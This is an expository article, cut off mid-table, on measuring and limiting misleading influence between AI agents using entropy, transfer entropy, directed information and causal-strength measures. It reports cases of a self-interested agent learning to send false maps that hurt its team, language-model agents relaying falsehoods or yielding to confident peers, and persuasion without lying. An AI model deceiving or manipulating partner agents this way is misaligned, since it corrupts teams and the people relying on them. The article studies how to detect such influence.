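# Measuring and limiting the influence of misleading messages between cooperating AI agents

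## Senders, receivers and misleading messages

A multi-agent system is a group of AI programs, or agents, that act in a shared environment. Each agent usually sees only part of that environment, so the agents send one another messages. For example, a search robot reports which rooms it has already covered, and a program that tests code sends the result to the program that releases the code. The simplest case has two agents, a sender and a receiver. The sender knows something the receiver doesn't and writes a message. The receiver reads the message and then acts, and how well the action turns out depends on what the sender knew.

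Communication works well while both agents pursue the same outcome. A misaligned sender has a different goal from the receiver, whether by design, through training or because of a fault, and can use its messages to steer the receiver. Researchers have used tools from information theory, econometrics and causal inference to measure how much messages influence a receiver, and some have tried to limit that influence during training.

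### Why cooperating teams are exposed

Many agents learn to communicate through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself towards those that earn reward. In cooperative training, designers reward the team as a whole, so the sender gains by being informative and the receiver gains by acting on what it reads. Nothing in training penalises a receiver for relying on messages too much. Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi (2024), in *The Power in Communication*, argue that agents trained this way come to depend on each other and have no experience of responding to a misaligned partner.

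Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this dependence can harm a team. They trained teams in grid worlds to share encoded observations with nearby teammates. Then they replaced one member with a self-interested agent, which earned only its own reward, and kept the others' behaviour fixed while it learned. In one task, six agents had to cover a map and were rewarded for each cell that nobody had visited before. The cooperative agents averaged 67.1 with messages and 63.2 when trained without them. After the self-interested agent learned what to send, its teammates fell to 45.6 while it collected 103.7. With its messages switched off, it collected only 45.5 and its teammates got 58.6. Most of the damage therefore came through its messages, and the team ended up worse off than one that had never communicated.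 In a path-planning task with sixteen agents, the drop was steeper, from 29.1 to 8.9, but the team still got 28.0 when the self-interested agent could not send messages.

The self-interested newcomer's training ignored the other agents' rewards but did not reward it for harming them. False messages helped it because the agents were competing for a limited supply of cells. In an environment without that competition, its messages made no difference to performance. Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained a decoder to reconstruct what a cooperative agent had observed from the message it sent. When they applied the decoder to the newcomer's messages, it produced false maps of the area covered.

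The result depends heavily on the teammates being fixed receivers, which no longer learn and so cannot discount a sender that has started to mislead them. When the teammates resumed training, they recovered to 60.8 in the coverage task and 27.1 in path planning, while the self-interested agent dropped to 32.9 and 5.6 respectively. Biologists also had to account for receivers that adapt. *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?* recounts that Dawkins and Krebs at first described animal signals as manipulation, which selection favours whether or not the receiver benefits. Six years later they added that selection also favours receivers that resist. The resulting arms race between senders and receivers may well end in honest signals.

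Teams of language models get their habits from a different kind of training, but they are similarly open to misleading messages. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) describes a scheduling test in which a faulty agent falsely told another that a conflicting appointment had been cancelled. The models refused direct requests to lie but passed on a falsehood when the person they worked for had given it to them as fact, so a misleading message can come from an agent that is behaving well. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) reports that in coordination games against adversarial peers, the models that kept cooperating in friendly conditions earned 5.4 times less than models prone to defect. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which language models abandoned correct answers to follow a majority or a confident peer.

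### What happens to communication when goals differ

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda for getting agents to work together, sorts interactions by how far the agents' payoffs agree. Under pure common interest, whatever raises one agent's payoff also raises the other's. Communication is easiest here, and the remaining problems are mostly practical, such as establishing a shared vocabulary, providing enough bandwidth and limiting delay. Under pure conflict, one agent's gain is always the other's loss. Communication is then pointless, because the receiver is better off not hearing any message the sender wants it to hear. Deception arises in the broad middle ground of mixed motives, where the receiver has some reason to listen and the sender has some reason to misrepresent.

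Dafoe and colleagues list several remedies for that middle ground. Cheap talk, meaning messages that take no effort or resources to send, becomes more effective as preferences align. When preferences don't align enough, a signal can gain credibility by requiring effort or resources, as a student's grades do. Mechanism design can provide rules that make telling the truth the sender's best choice. Cryptography can let the owner of information release it for one narrow purpose and otherwise keep it private. Norms can also help, such as a commitment by machine agents to avoid deception.

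Most of this assumes that somebody knows the goals differ. The grid-world team was in a harder position because its members had learned their responses while they all shared the same goal. When one member's goal changed, the others kept responding as before.

Senders and receivers with different goals can still communicate informatively. In *Communication and Common Interest*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) sampled a large space of games in which sending a signal does not itself reduce the sender's payoff. They looked for equilibria, pairs of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. A small share of games with zero common interest had an equilibrium with informative signals, and the share rose steadily as common interest increased.

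A sender can also steer a receiver without lying. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes a game with three possible states and three acts. In the first state, the receiver's best act gives it 10 and the sender 2. The second state has the same payoffs but a different best act for the receiver, and choosing the wrong one of these two acts gives both sides nothing. A compromise act gives the sender 10 and the receiver 8 in either state. In the third state, both sides want the same thing. The sender therefore uses a single message for the first two states. The receiver, facing even odds between them, takes the compromise because a certain 8 is better than an even chance of 10 or 0. It has understood the message but gets 2 less than it would with a full report. This is persuasion, because the sender chose its messages to move the receiver's action towards what the sender wants, and a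 check for false statements would not detect it.

### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

The basic measures come from *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), in which Shannon asked how much information a telegraph or telephone line can carry. He set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem, so the measures depend only on probabilities.

Entropy is the amount of uncertainty in a quantity X that takes each value x with probability p(x):

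H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. A yes-or-no event with probability 0.3 has an entropy of 0.521 + 0.360 = 0.881 bits, a little less than the coin toss, because "no" is more likely than "yes".

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

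I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average entropy that remains in X once Y is known. Suppose a sender sees the result of a fair coin flip and names the correct face nine times in ten, whichever face came up. Before the message, the receiver has 1 bit of uncertainty. Afterwards, one face has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, which leaves 0.469 bits. The mutual information between coin and message is the difference, 0.531 bits. Mutual information is never negative, since learning Y cannot raise the average uncertainty about X, and it is zero only when X and Y are independent.

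Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

If P is the receiver's probabilities after the message "heads" (0.9 and 0.1) and Q is its probabilities before (0.5 each), then D(P‖Q) = 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2 = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits. This matches the previous figure because mutual information is the KL divergence between the distributions after and before a message, averaged over messages. KL divergence is zero only when P and Q are equal, and it is infinite if P allows an outcome that Q rules out. Swapping the two distributions changes the answer (to 0.737 bits here), so KL divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

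### Three separate questions about a message

Each of these formulas compares two things, and much confusion comes from comparing the wrong two. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) clears up some of this confusion for agents that develop their own signals during training.

Lowe and colleagues use the term positive signalling when an agent's messages are statistically dependent on its observations or actions. A common score for this, speaker consistency, is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, so the formula has no term for the receiver.

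Lowe and colleagues define positive listening as the existence of at least one message that changes the receiver's expected course of action, compared with an empty message. Their experiments found that signalling can develop even when no agent is listening. They trained pairs of agents on simple matrix games, in which each agent picks an action and a payoff table determines both rewards, and added a message channel. In one scenario, the messages carried information about the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent or on the game. Lowe and colleagues attribute such signals to the task and the architecture of the agents' networks. When they surveyed the field, most of the scores in use measured signalling rather than listening.

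Researchers often test whether messages help the receiver by adding a communication channel and checking whether the agents' reward rises. Lowe and colleagues accept that a rise in reward shows that the agents are using the channel somehow, but they regard it as a coarse measure, partly because a higher reward under one training method than another may come mainly from better actions rather than better messages. When the agents' goals differ, the sender's reward and the receiver's can also move in opposite directions, and a team total may hide that.

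Piazza and colleagues define misaligned communication as messages that impair the recipient's performance, whether or not anyone intended it and whether or not an adversary is present. This definition is practical because nobody needs to establish a motive. It does require a baseline, because a message can leave the recipient better off than silence would but worse off than an honest report would.

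### Four testers

A small example from economics shows how all three questions apply to the same message. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the founding paper of a theory of strategic disclosure, describes a prosecutor and a judge who both believe there is a 0.3 probability that a defendant is guilty. The judge wants a just verdict, while the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run but must report its outcome in full, and the judge knows how the investigation works. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, even though the judge knows that 70% are innocent.

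A software team can have the same structure. A tester agent knows whether a code change is sound, which it is with probability 0.3. A deploying agent must ship the change or hold it, and is right to ship sound changes and hold faulty ones. Both kinds of mistake are equally bad, so it ships only if it thinks soundness at least 50% likely. Consider four testers:

| Tester | Message | How often the change ships | How often the receiver is right |
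|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | None | 0 | 0.70 |
| Honest | The truth | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Persuasive | "Sound" for every sound change and for 3/7 of faulty ones | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Inverted | The opposite of the truth, to a receiver trained on the honest tester | 0.70 | 0 |

With a silent tester the deploying agent has only the prior probability of 0.3 to go on, so it holds everything and is right about the 70% of changes that are faulty. The persuasive tester behaves like a lenient test suite, one that every sound change passes and three faulty changes in seven pass as well. The message "sound" then covers 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 of all changes, and exactly half of those are sound. A deploying agent that knows the rule reads the message correctly, as even odds, and ships. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that ties go the sender's way; a slightly stricter test would remove the tie at almost no cost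 to the sender.)

The inverted tester can keep misleading the deploying agent only because that agent has stopped learning. The deploying agent learned earlier that "sound" means sound, so it now ships every faulty change and holds every sound one. If it had kept learning from its results, it could have reversed its interpretation and been right every time, because the messages still distinguish sound changes from faulty ones without error.

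The honest, persuasive and inverted testers all send messages that depend on the change, and all of them influence the receiver. They differ in how they affect the receiver's accuracy, and the size of that effect depends on the baseline. The persuasive tester does no harm compared with silence, since the receiver's accuracy is 0.70 in both cases. Compared with honest signalling, in which messages report what the sender knows so that the receiver can act well by its own goal, it doubles the rate of shipping and lowers the receiver's accuracy by 0.30. If manipulation means influence that serves the sender's goal and harms the receiver compared with an honest message, then a tester that wants changes shipped is manipulating the receiver here, even though the receiver doesn't misread any of its messages. The inverted tester is harder to classify, because its messages could come from a saboteur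 or from a harmless tester with a flipped output bit.

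## Influence measured from observed behaviour

Often the only evidence of how one agent affects another is a log of what both did. Granger causality, transfer entropy and directed information require only such a log. All three are based on comparing how well the receiver's next action can be predicted with and without the sender's messages.

### Granger causality

The idea comes from economics, where researchers can observe an economy but can rarely rerun it. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, defined causality in terms of prediction, assuming that the future cannot cause the past. In this sense, a series X causes a series Y if the next value of Y can be predicted with a smaller error variance from all the information in the universe so far than from the same information without X.

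Nobody can run that test, so Granger replaced the universe with a chosen set of recorded series and allowed only linear predictions, which are weighted sums of past values. An analyst fits one regression of Y on its own past and another on the past of both series. The standard score is:

F(X→Y) = ln (error variance without X / error variance with X)

Suppose a lead vehicle announces a random speed adjustment at each step, with variance 1. A following vehicle makes the same adjustment one step later, plus an independent random error that also has variance 1. The follower's own past does not help predict its next adjustment, so without the announcements the prediction errors have a variance of 2. With the announcements, only the follower's random error remains, and the variance falls to 1. The score is ln(2/1), or 0.693.

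The result also depends on how often the data are recorded. If the follower reacts after one step but the log covers only every second step, the influence can look instantaneous. Granger suspected that many apparently simultaneous effects in economics would disappear if economists took readings more often. Coarse timestamps in agents' logs can cause the same problem.

### Transfer entropy

Linear regression can miss a dependence that isn't a weighted sum. Mutual information picks up dependence of any kind, but it is symmetric, so it gives no direction. Comparing Y now with X one step earlier supplies a direction, although two series with a shared history can still score highly in both directions. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, dealt with this by conditioning on the receiver's own past:

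T(X→Y) = H(Yₜ | past of Y) − H(Yₜ | past of Y, past of X)

Transfer entropy from agent X to agent Y is the number of bits by which X's past reduces the uncertainty about Y's next step, beyond what Y's own past already removes. In practice, an analyst chooses how many earlier steps to include.

Schreiber tested transfer entropy on a simulated chain of 100 units in which influence could run in only one direction. Transfer entropy in the opposite direction was consistent with zero at every coupling strength, while delayed mutual information was positive in both directions over part of the range. Schreiber also applied both measures to the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with apnoea. Delayed mutual information was almost the same in both directions, but transfer entropy was mostly larger from heart to breath. Schreiber noted, however, that both signals could be responding to an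 external trigger.

Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) showed in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that the two measures are equivalent for series that jointly follow a Gaussian, or bell-curve, distribution. The entropy of a Gaussian variable depends only on its variance σ² and equals ½ ln(2πeσ²). Transfer entropy is the difference between two such entropies, which is half the logarithm of the ratio of the variances. Granger's score is therefore exactly twice the transfer entropy when both use natural logarithms. For the two vehicles, transfer entropy is half the Granger score of 0.693, which is about 0.347 nats, or 0.5 bits.

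Outside the Gaussian case, the choice between transfer entropy and Granger's score is partly practical. Transfer entropy needs no assumption about the form of the dependence, but it is harder to estimate. Barnett and colleagues note that simple estimators that sort data into bins often fail to converge on the right value. They also knew of no general significance test for transfer entropy, whereas Granger's score has a standard one for large samples.

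Transfer entropy and Granger causality can both be low even when the receiver does everything the sender tells it. Suppose a sender alternates between "left" and "right" and the receiver obeys each message one step later. The receiver's last move is enough to predict its next one, so the messages don't improve the prediction and transfer entropy is zero. Schreiber's simulated chain settled into a similar alternating pattern at one coupling strength, where mutual information was 1 bit and transfer entropy was zero. Schreiber considered zero the right answer because the units were exchanging no new information. Granger likewise accepted that, under the 1969 definition, a series that is perfectly predictable from its own past can have no other cause. But a zero score would miss a misaligned sender's influence in such a case, since the receiver would have moved differently if the messages had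 been different. More generally, *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) uses the equivalence of the two measures for Gaussian variables to show that a penalty from correlation lowers both.

Bian and Bollt prove in *The problem of infinite information flow* that transfer entropy is either zero or infinite for a wide class of systems in which continuous variables determine the next value without noise. In those systems, an analyst can use it to detect influence, but not to compare the sizes of two influences without first rounding the data into discrete steps.

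### Directed information

Engineers arrived at a similar measure by studying conversations. In work published in English in 1973, Hans Marko described two communicating parties as coupled random processes and defined a separate flow of information in each direction. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Marko applied this to the behaviour of two monkeys. In a pattern he called "dictator", one monkey generated more new information than the other and passed on more of it.

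James Massey gave the measure its present form in 1990. For a sequence of messages X and a sequence of actions Y, each n steps long, directed information is:

I(Xⁿ→Yⁿ) = Σ I(Xⁱ; Yᵢ | Yⁱ⁻¹), summed over steps i = 1 to n

Here Xⁱ is the first i messages, Yᵢ is the action at step i, and Yⁱ⁻¹ is the earlier actions. Mutual information between the two sequences has the same expansion, except that Xⁿ, the full set of messages, replaces Xⁱ in every term. Mutual information therefore includes any dependence between a message and the actions that came before it, while directed information includes only the messages that had already arrived when the receiver acted.

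*Finite State Channels With and Without Feedback via Directed Information* (Permuter, 2008) shows how much mutual information and directed information can differ. An agent chooses between two actions at random with equal probability, and each message repeats the agent's previous action. Over n steps, the mutual information between messages and actions is n − 1 bits, which looks like almost complete control, but the directed information from messages to actions is zero.

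A two-step exchange with some real influence can be worked out by hand. At step 1, a fair coin toss decides the sender's message, and the receiver's action matches it nine times in ten. At step 2, the sender reports what the receiver did at step 1, and a new coin toss, independent of both messages, decides the receiver's second action.

| Step | Forward: messages to action | Backward: earlier action to message |
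|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Total | 0.531 | 0.469 |

The forward term at step 1 is I(X₁; Y₁) = 0.531 bits, as in the earlier example of a coin named correctly nine times in ten. At step 2, the forward term is zero because no message helps to predict the second action. The backward term at step 2 is I(Y₁; X₂ | X₁), the information that the first action gives about the second message once the first message is known. The second message is a copy of the first action, and the first message left 0.469 bits of uncertainty about that action, so the backward term is 0.469 bits.

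The two totals add up to exactly 1 bit, and so does the mutual information between both messages and both actions. (Together, the messages identify the first action with certainty and reveal nothing about the second.) This is an instance of a conservation law:

I(Xⁿ; Yⁿ) = I(Xⁿ→Yⁿ) + I(Yⁿ⁻¹→Xⁿ)

The backward term uses Yⁿ⁻¹ because the message comes first within each step, so only earlier actions can have affected it. Marko discussed the conservation of information before Massey formalised it. This conservation law holds because the probability of any exchange is a product of two sets of factors, one for how each message depends on what came before and one for how each action does. *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing* (Permuter, Kim and Weissman, 2009) also interprets the law in terms of file size. An engineer who compresses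 the log as if messages don't affect actions wastes as many bits as the forward flow. Ignoring the effect of actions on messages wastes the backward flow, and ignoring both effects wastes the whole mutual information.

The direction of information flow matters when limiting influence, because a sender that faithfully reports what the receiver has just done creates mutual information without influencing the receiver. A penalty on the mutual information between the two sequences would penalise those reports, but a penalty on only the flow from sender to receiver would not.

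The notebook entry *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021) explains how these two easily confused measures differ. Directed information is a sum of terms similar to transfer entropy, so it grows with the length of the exchange. Transfer entropy uses a fixed number of past steps and stays constant if the agents' behaviour doesn't change over time. Massey's formula for directed information also includes the current message, while Schreiber's formula for transfer entropy includes only earlier ones. If an agent reads a message and acts on it within the same logged step, transfer entropy misses the effect unless the analyst shifts one of the series.

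Some recent theoretical work applies directed information to language models. Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, treats a language model as a channel with feedback, since each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produces becomes part of its input for the next. Bai uses directed information to measure influence within that process and identifies next-token prediction with Granger's kind of inference. Tsur and colleagues describe a proposal to use directed information to quantify how much a model's context affects the text it generates, including during prompting and reasoning. In a team, a partner's messages would be part of that context, so the formula applies directly, but it is hard to estimate because every term depends on the entire history of the conversation.

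### What information is worth to a bettor

A number of bits is hard to interpret as a gain or a loss. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, gave it an exact monetary meaning in one setting. A gambler receives tips over a private wire about games between two equally matched teams and can still bet at even odds. If the tips are right nine times in ten, staking everything on each tip gives the highest expected capital, but the gambler almost certainly goes broke eventually. Kelly instead considered a gambler who maximises the long-run growth rate of capital.

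The best stake is then 80% of the gambler's current capital on every tip. A correct tip multiplies the capital by 1.8 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.2, so the average number of doublings per bet is 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2 = 0.531. This equals the mutual information between tip and result, and corresponds to growth of about 44% per bet.

Permuter, Kim and Weissman extended the result to races whose outcomes depend on earlier ones. When tips arrive one at a time, they raise the growth rate by the directed information from tips to results, divided by the number of races. In one of their examples, which has two horses, if the last winner wins again with probability 0.8 and the tips are right nine times in ten, the tips are worth 0.358 doublings per race by their formula. This is less than 0.531 because the bettor already knows the past winners, which make the next result easier to guess.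 If the bettor could see the whole sequence of tips in advance, the gain would be the full mutual information.

The equality holds only if the bettor can reinvest winnings, divide the stake freely between outcomes and bet at a track that takes no cut. In a general stock market, Permuter and colleagues prove only that directed information is an upper limit on the gain. The bettor must also care about growth. Kelly gives the example of a gambler who may bet one dollar a week and cannot reinvest. This gambler should bet the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return, and the value of a tip then no longer equals its mutual information.

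The deploying agent in the software example is closer to Kelly's one-dollar gambler, since it must either ship a change or hold it. The persuasive tester's messages carry 0.881 − 0.6 = 0.281 bits of information about whether a change is sound. Someone betting on whether changes are sound could profit from these messages, but the deploying agent is right 70% of the time with or without them.

Finally, the bettor must know how reliable the tips are. If the tips are no better than coin tosses but the bettor assumes they are right nine times in ten, capital shrinks by about 40% per bet, or 0.737 doublings. Permuter and colleagues call the general form of this loss directed lautum information ("lautum" is "mutual" spelled backwards). The betting result concerns the information tips carry about the races, which is different from their influence on the bettor. In this example, the tips carry zero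 bits about the races but a full bit about the bets, because the bettor follows every tip.

### Two agents that read the same instruction

Granger recognised that a missing series can make one series falsely appear to cause another, and his example can be adapted to the two vehicles. Suppose the lead vehicle no longer affects the follower. A control room broadcasts the same random speed adjustment to both, with variance 1. The lead vehicle reports the adjustment at once and the follower carries it out one step later, each with an independent random error of variance 1.

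An analyst who has only the two vehicles' logs finds that the lead vehicle's reports reduce the variance of the prediction errors from 2 to 1.5. Granger's score is ln(4/3) = 0.288, and transfer entropy is 0.21 bits. If the analyst adds the control room's broadcasts to the log, the error variance is 1 with or without the lead vehicle's reports, and both scores fall to zero. The lead vehicle appeared to influence the other vehicle only because it reacted to the broadcast sooner.

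The problem is worse without the random errors. Suppose the instruction at each step is a fair coin toss, which the sender repeats immediately and the receiver follows one step later. Transfer entropy from sender to receiver is then one bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A receiver that ignored the instruction and copied every message would produce a log with the same probabilities. An analyst therefore cannot distinguish the two receivers using any formula computed from the messages and actions alone, however much data they collect.

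Agents in a team often share instructions, documents or training, so common causes of their behaviour are likely to be widespread. A chain of agents can also produce misleading links. If A writes only to B and B writes only to C, transfer entropy from A to C can still be positive. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) reports that in tree-shaped networks, transfer entropy without appropriate conditioning finds many links that do not exist. The link from A to C is wrong as a map of who writes to whom, but A may well be influencing C through B.

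### A message combined with a hidden bit

Logs can also conceal real influence. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) uses the exclusive-or function, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. Suppose a receiver switches a valve when the message is 1 and leaves it alone when the message is 0. The inputs are the message and a hidden bit, which is 1 if the valve was open beforehand. If another process resets the valve to open or closed with equal probability before each message, the valve is equally likely to end up open whichever message arrives. A log of only the messages and final positions would therefore tend to show no correlation between them, even though the message determines whether the receiver switches the valve.

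| Message | Valve open before | Valve open after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the message and the starting position are independent fair coin tosses, the valve ends up open half the time after either message. Knowing the message leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about the result, so mutual information, transfer entropy and directed information are all zero. But the message decides the outcome for any given starting position, so the score rises from 0 to 1 bit once the starting position is logged and taken into account.

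In another example from James and colleagues, nothing resets the valve, so its starting position is the receiver's own previous action, which is already in the log. Transfer entropy is then 1 bit. (Granger's linear test still gives zero, since neither input is correlated with the result.) James and colleagues object to reading even this bit as a flow from sender to receiver. An analyst who considers the message first and then adds the valve's earlier position would assign the same bit to the receiver's own past. The bit comes from the two inputs together, and conditioning on one input doesn't subtract its contribution. They say directed information has the same flaw because it is essentially a sum of transfer entropies.

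This objection is less serious than the hidden bit for somebody trying to limit influence. James and colleagues accept that transfer entropy measures reduced uncertainty, and a different message would have left the valve in a different position every time. The hidden bit is harder to deal with because the analyst may not know that a variable is missing. Adding that variable lowers the score from 1 bit to 0 for the shared instruction and raises it from 0 to 1 bit for the valve. A score computed without it can therefore be too high or too low, and the analyst can't tell which from the score's size. Schreiber suggested conditioning on known common causes but warned that conditioning on many variables poses immense numerical problems.

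Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that only disturbing a system and observing the consequences can identify its physical causes unambiguously. If an experimenter sets the message by hand, the receiver that copies messages changes its behaviour, while the one that follows the control room does not. The valve is equally likely to end up open whichever message the experimenter sends, so the effect appears only when different messages are compared from the same starting position. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) introduces a similar measure to detect when a robot arm can move an object. The measure resembles a one-step transfer entropy, but it conditions on the full state of the environment and assumes that the arm chooses its actions at random.

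## Influence measured by changing the message

When an experimenter sets a message by hand, the message no longer depends on whatever would normally have produced it. If the receiver's action still varies with the message, an instruction shared by both agents cannot be the reason. Researchers call this an intervention and write it as do(x), a notation from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. p(y | do(x)) is the probability that the receiver takes action y when the experimenter sets the message to x, while p(y | x) is how often the receiver took action y in logged cases where the message was x. The two can differ whenever something else affects both the message and the action.

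Intervening on an AI agent is often easy, because an experimenter can save the receiving agent's full input, change the message and run the agent again.

### Information flow

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, put interventional probabilities into the formula for mutual information:

I(X→Y) = Σ p(x) p(y | do(x)) log₂ [p(y | do(x)) / Σ p(x′) p(y | do(x′))]

The fraction compares the probability of an action after one message with its average probability over all messages. In the coin-toss example, the two receivers have identical logs, but the one that copies messages scores 1 bit and the one that follows the control room scores 0.

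Ay and Polani give a similar example with two agents that alternate between 0 and 1 and are always in opposite states. In the first version, each agent copies the other's last state. In the second, each agent flips its own last state and ignores its partner. Transfer entropy is zero in both versions, but information flow is 1 bit when the agents copy each other and zero when they don't.

An experimenter can also set other variables while changing the message. Suppose two messengers always report the same coin toss to a receiver. One kind of receiver obeys the first messenger whatever the second one sends. Another kind obeys when the messengers agree and picks at random when they disagree. Both kinds behave identically in the log because the messengers never disagree. Once the experimenter sets the two messages separately, the first messenger's information flow is 1 bit for the first kind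 of receiver and 0.31 bits for the second.

An analyst can sometimes work out the effect of an intervention from a log alone. *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* describes the usual method, which is to adjust for a suitable set of recorded variables, such as the common causes of the message and the action. The analyst compares actions after different messages within each value of the common cause, then averages the results. This works for the two vehicles with random errors if the log includes the control room's broadcasts. It fails for the coin-toss receivers because the message matches the instruction in every log entry.

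### Cutting the link between sender and receiver

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) objected in *Quantifying causal influences* that information flow can give the wrong answer when the receiver has a second input. For the valve from the previous section, information flow is zero when the starting position is random. Setting the starting position as well raises it to 1 bit, but only if the message doesn't depend on that position. If the sender normally copies the position into its message, setting the position also determines the message, and the flow drops to zero again.

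Janzing and colleagues therefore began with what a measure of causal strength should satisfy. They proposed five requirements:

- If a set of links has zero strength, the causal graph without those links must still fit the data.
- If the message is the only thing connecting the two agents, the strength equals the mutual information between message and action.
- The strength depends only on how the receiver responds to its inputs and how often those inputs occur together. The sender's reasons for writing the message are irrelevant.
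- The strength is at least as large as the mutual information between message and action once the receiver's other inputs are known.
- If a set of links has zero strength, so does every smaller set within it.

They don't claim that every reasonable measure must meet these requirements. Their own measure does, and it comes from imagining that somebody cuts the wire between the agents. The receiver then gets random messages, in the same proportions as the sender's usual ones but unrelated to anything else. Causal strength is the KL divergence between how the whole system behaves before and after the cut:

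C(X→Y) = Σ p(x,z) p(y | x,z) log₂ [p(y | x,z) / Σ p(x′) p(y | x′,z)]

Here z stands for the receiver's other inputs. The valve scores 1 bit because the formula compares different messages for the same starting position. An analyst can imitate the cut by shuffling messages between occasions and running the receiver, or a model of it, on the shuffled data.

Causal strength and transfer entropy differ widely when agents respond to each other reliably. Janzing and colleagues consider two agents that copy each other's last move with occasional errors. By their formulas, an error rate of 10% gives a causal strength of 0.53 bits and a transfer entropy of 0.21 bits. At an error rate of 1%, causal strength rises to 0.92 bits but transfer entropy falls to 0.06 bits, so transfer entropy nearly misses the influence when the agents copy each other almost perfectly.

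The strengths of separate links don't add up to their joint strength. Suppose a sender repeats one bit in three messages and the receiver goes with the majority. Cutting any one link changes nothing, because the other two messages still agree, so each link has zero strength. Cutting all three shows a joint strength of 1 bit. An audit that tested one message at a time would find no influence. Joint strength can also exceed the information in the message. If ten receivers copy one coin toss, the ten links have a joint strength of 10 bits.

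*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) criticises the reliance on formal requirements and argues that a measure should answer a stated causal question. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) notes that causal strength doesn't measure how much the sender itself contributed, and that Janzing and colleagues never intended it to. An agent that passes on somebody else's falsehood gets the same score as one that made it up, because the third requirement excludes the message's origin.

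### The causal influence of communication

Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication, or CIC, as a direct measure of positive listening. It is the mutual information between the message and the receiver's action when an experimenter sets the messages. The one-step version needs access to both agents' policies, the rules that give the probability of each message or action in a given situation. It works as follows:

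1. Draw a new situation and give each agent its observation.
2. Read the probability p(m) of each possible message from the sender's policy.
3. Give the receiver each message in turn, leave its observation unchanged, and read its action probabilities p(a | m).
4. Multiply these to get p(a,m) = p(a | m) p(m), and add up over messages to get p(a).
5. Calculate the mutual information within this situation, Σ p(a,m) log [p(a,m) / (p(a) p(m))].
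6. Repeat for many situations and average the results.

Suppose a search robot at one junction sends "left" with probability 0.8 and "right" with probability 0.2, and its partner follows the message nine times in ten. The partner then goes left with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so its choice has an entropy of 0.827 bits. Knowing the message reduces the entropy to 0.469 bits. The CIC at this junction is the difference, 0.358 bits.

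Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a version for single messages, which they added to agents' rewards during training. It compares the receiver's policy after the actual message m with its policy averaged over alternative messages m′:

c(m) = D( p(a | m, s, u) ‖ Σ p(m′) p(a | m′, s, u) )

Here s is what the receiver sees and u is the state of its memory. At the junction, "left" scores 0.116 bits because the partner would probably have gone left anyway, while "right" scores 1.323 bits. Weighted by how often the robot sends each message, these average 0.358 bits, which equals the CIC. The single-message version helps find the moments when a sender mattered. In experiments by Jaques and colleagues, an agent's influence exceeded its average in fewer than 10% of time steps, so an average over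 a whole run can hide a few decisive messages.

Jaques and colleagues describe their method as counterfactual, which is narrower than an intervention in general. An intervention estimates a message's effect across cases, while a counterfactual concerns what a particular receiver, with the same view and memory, would have done in one case after a different message. This is straightforward to calculate for agents whose inputs the experimenter has stored, but not for people, because nobody can rerun the moment.

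### Messages that predicted actions but changed nothing

Lowe and colleagues used CIC to examine the agents described earlier, whose messages carried information about their own next actions. In each round, two agents saw a pair of payoff tables, took turns sending a message and then acted at the same time. The payoffs were random and changed every round, which gave each agent a reason to find out what the other would do. Agents had two, four or eight possible actions, and always had two more possible messages than actions.

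Lowe and colleagues found that changing an agent's messages by hand hardly affected its partner's behaviour, even though the agents' speaker consistency was far above the level for random messages, which suggested that they were communicating. They also trained new agents that received random symbols in place of their partners' messages. These agents could not have learned to communicate, but their speaker consistency was about the same.

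| Actions per agent | Speaker consistency | Speaker consistency, scrambled | CIC above its minimum | Games with almost no influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.202 | 0.198 | 0.022 | 89.3% |
| 4 | 0.510 | 0.487 | 0.005 | 97.9% |
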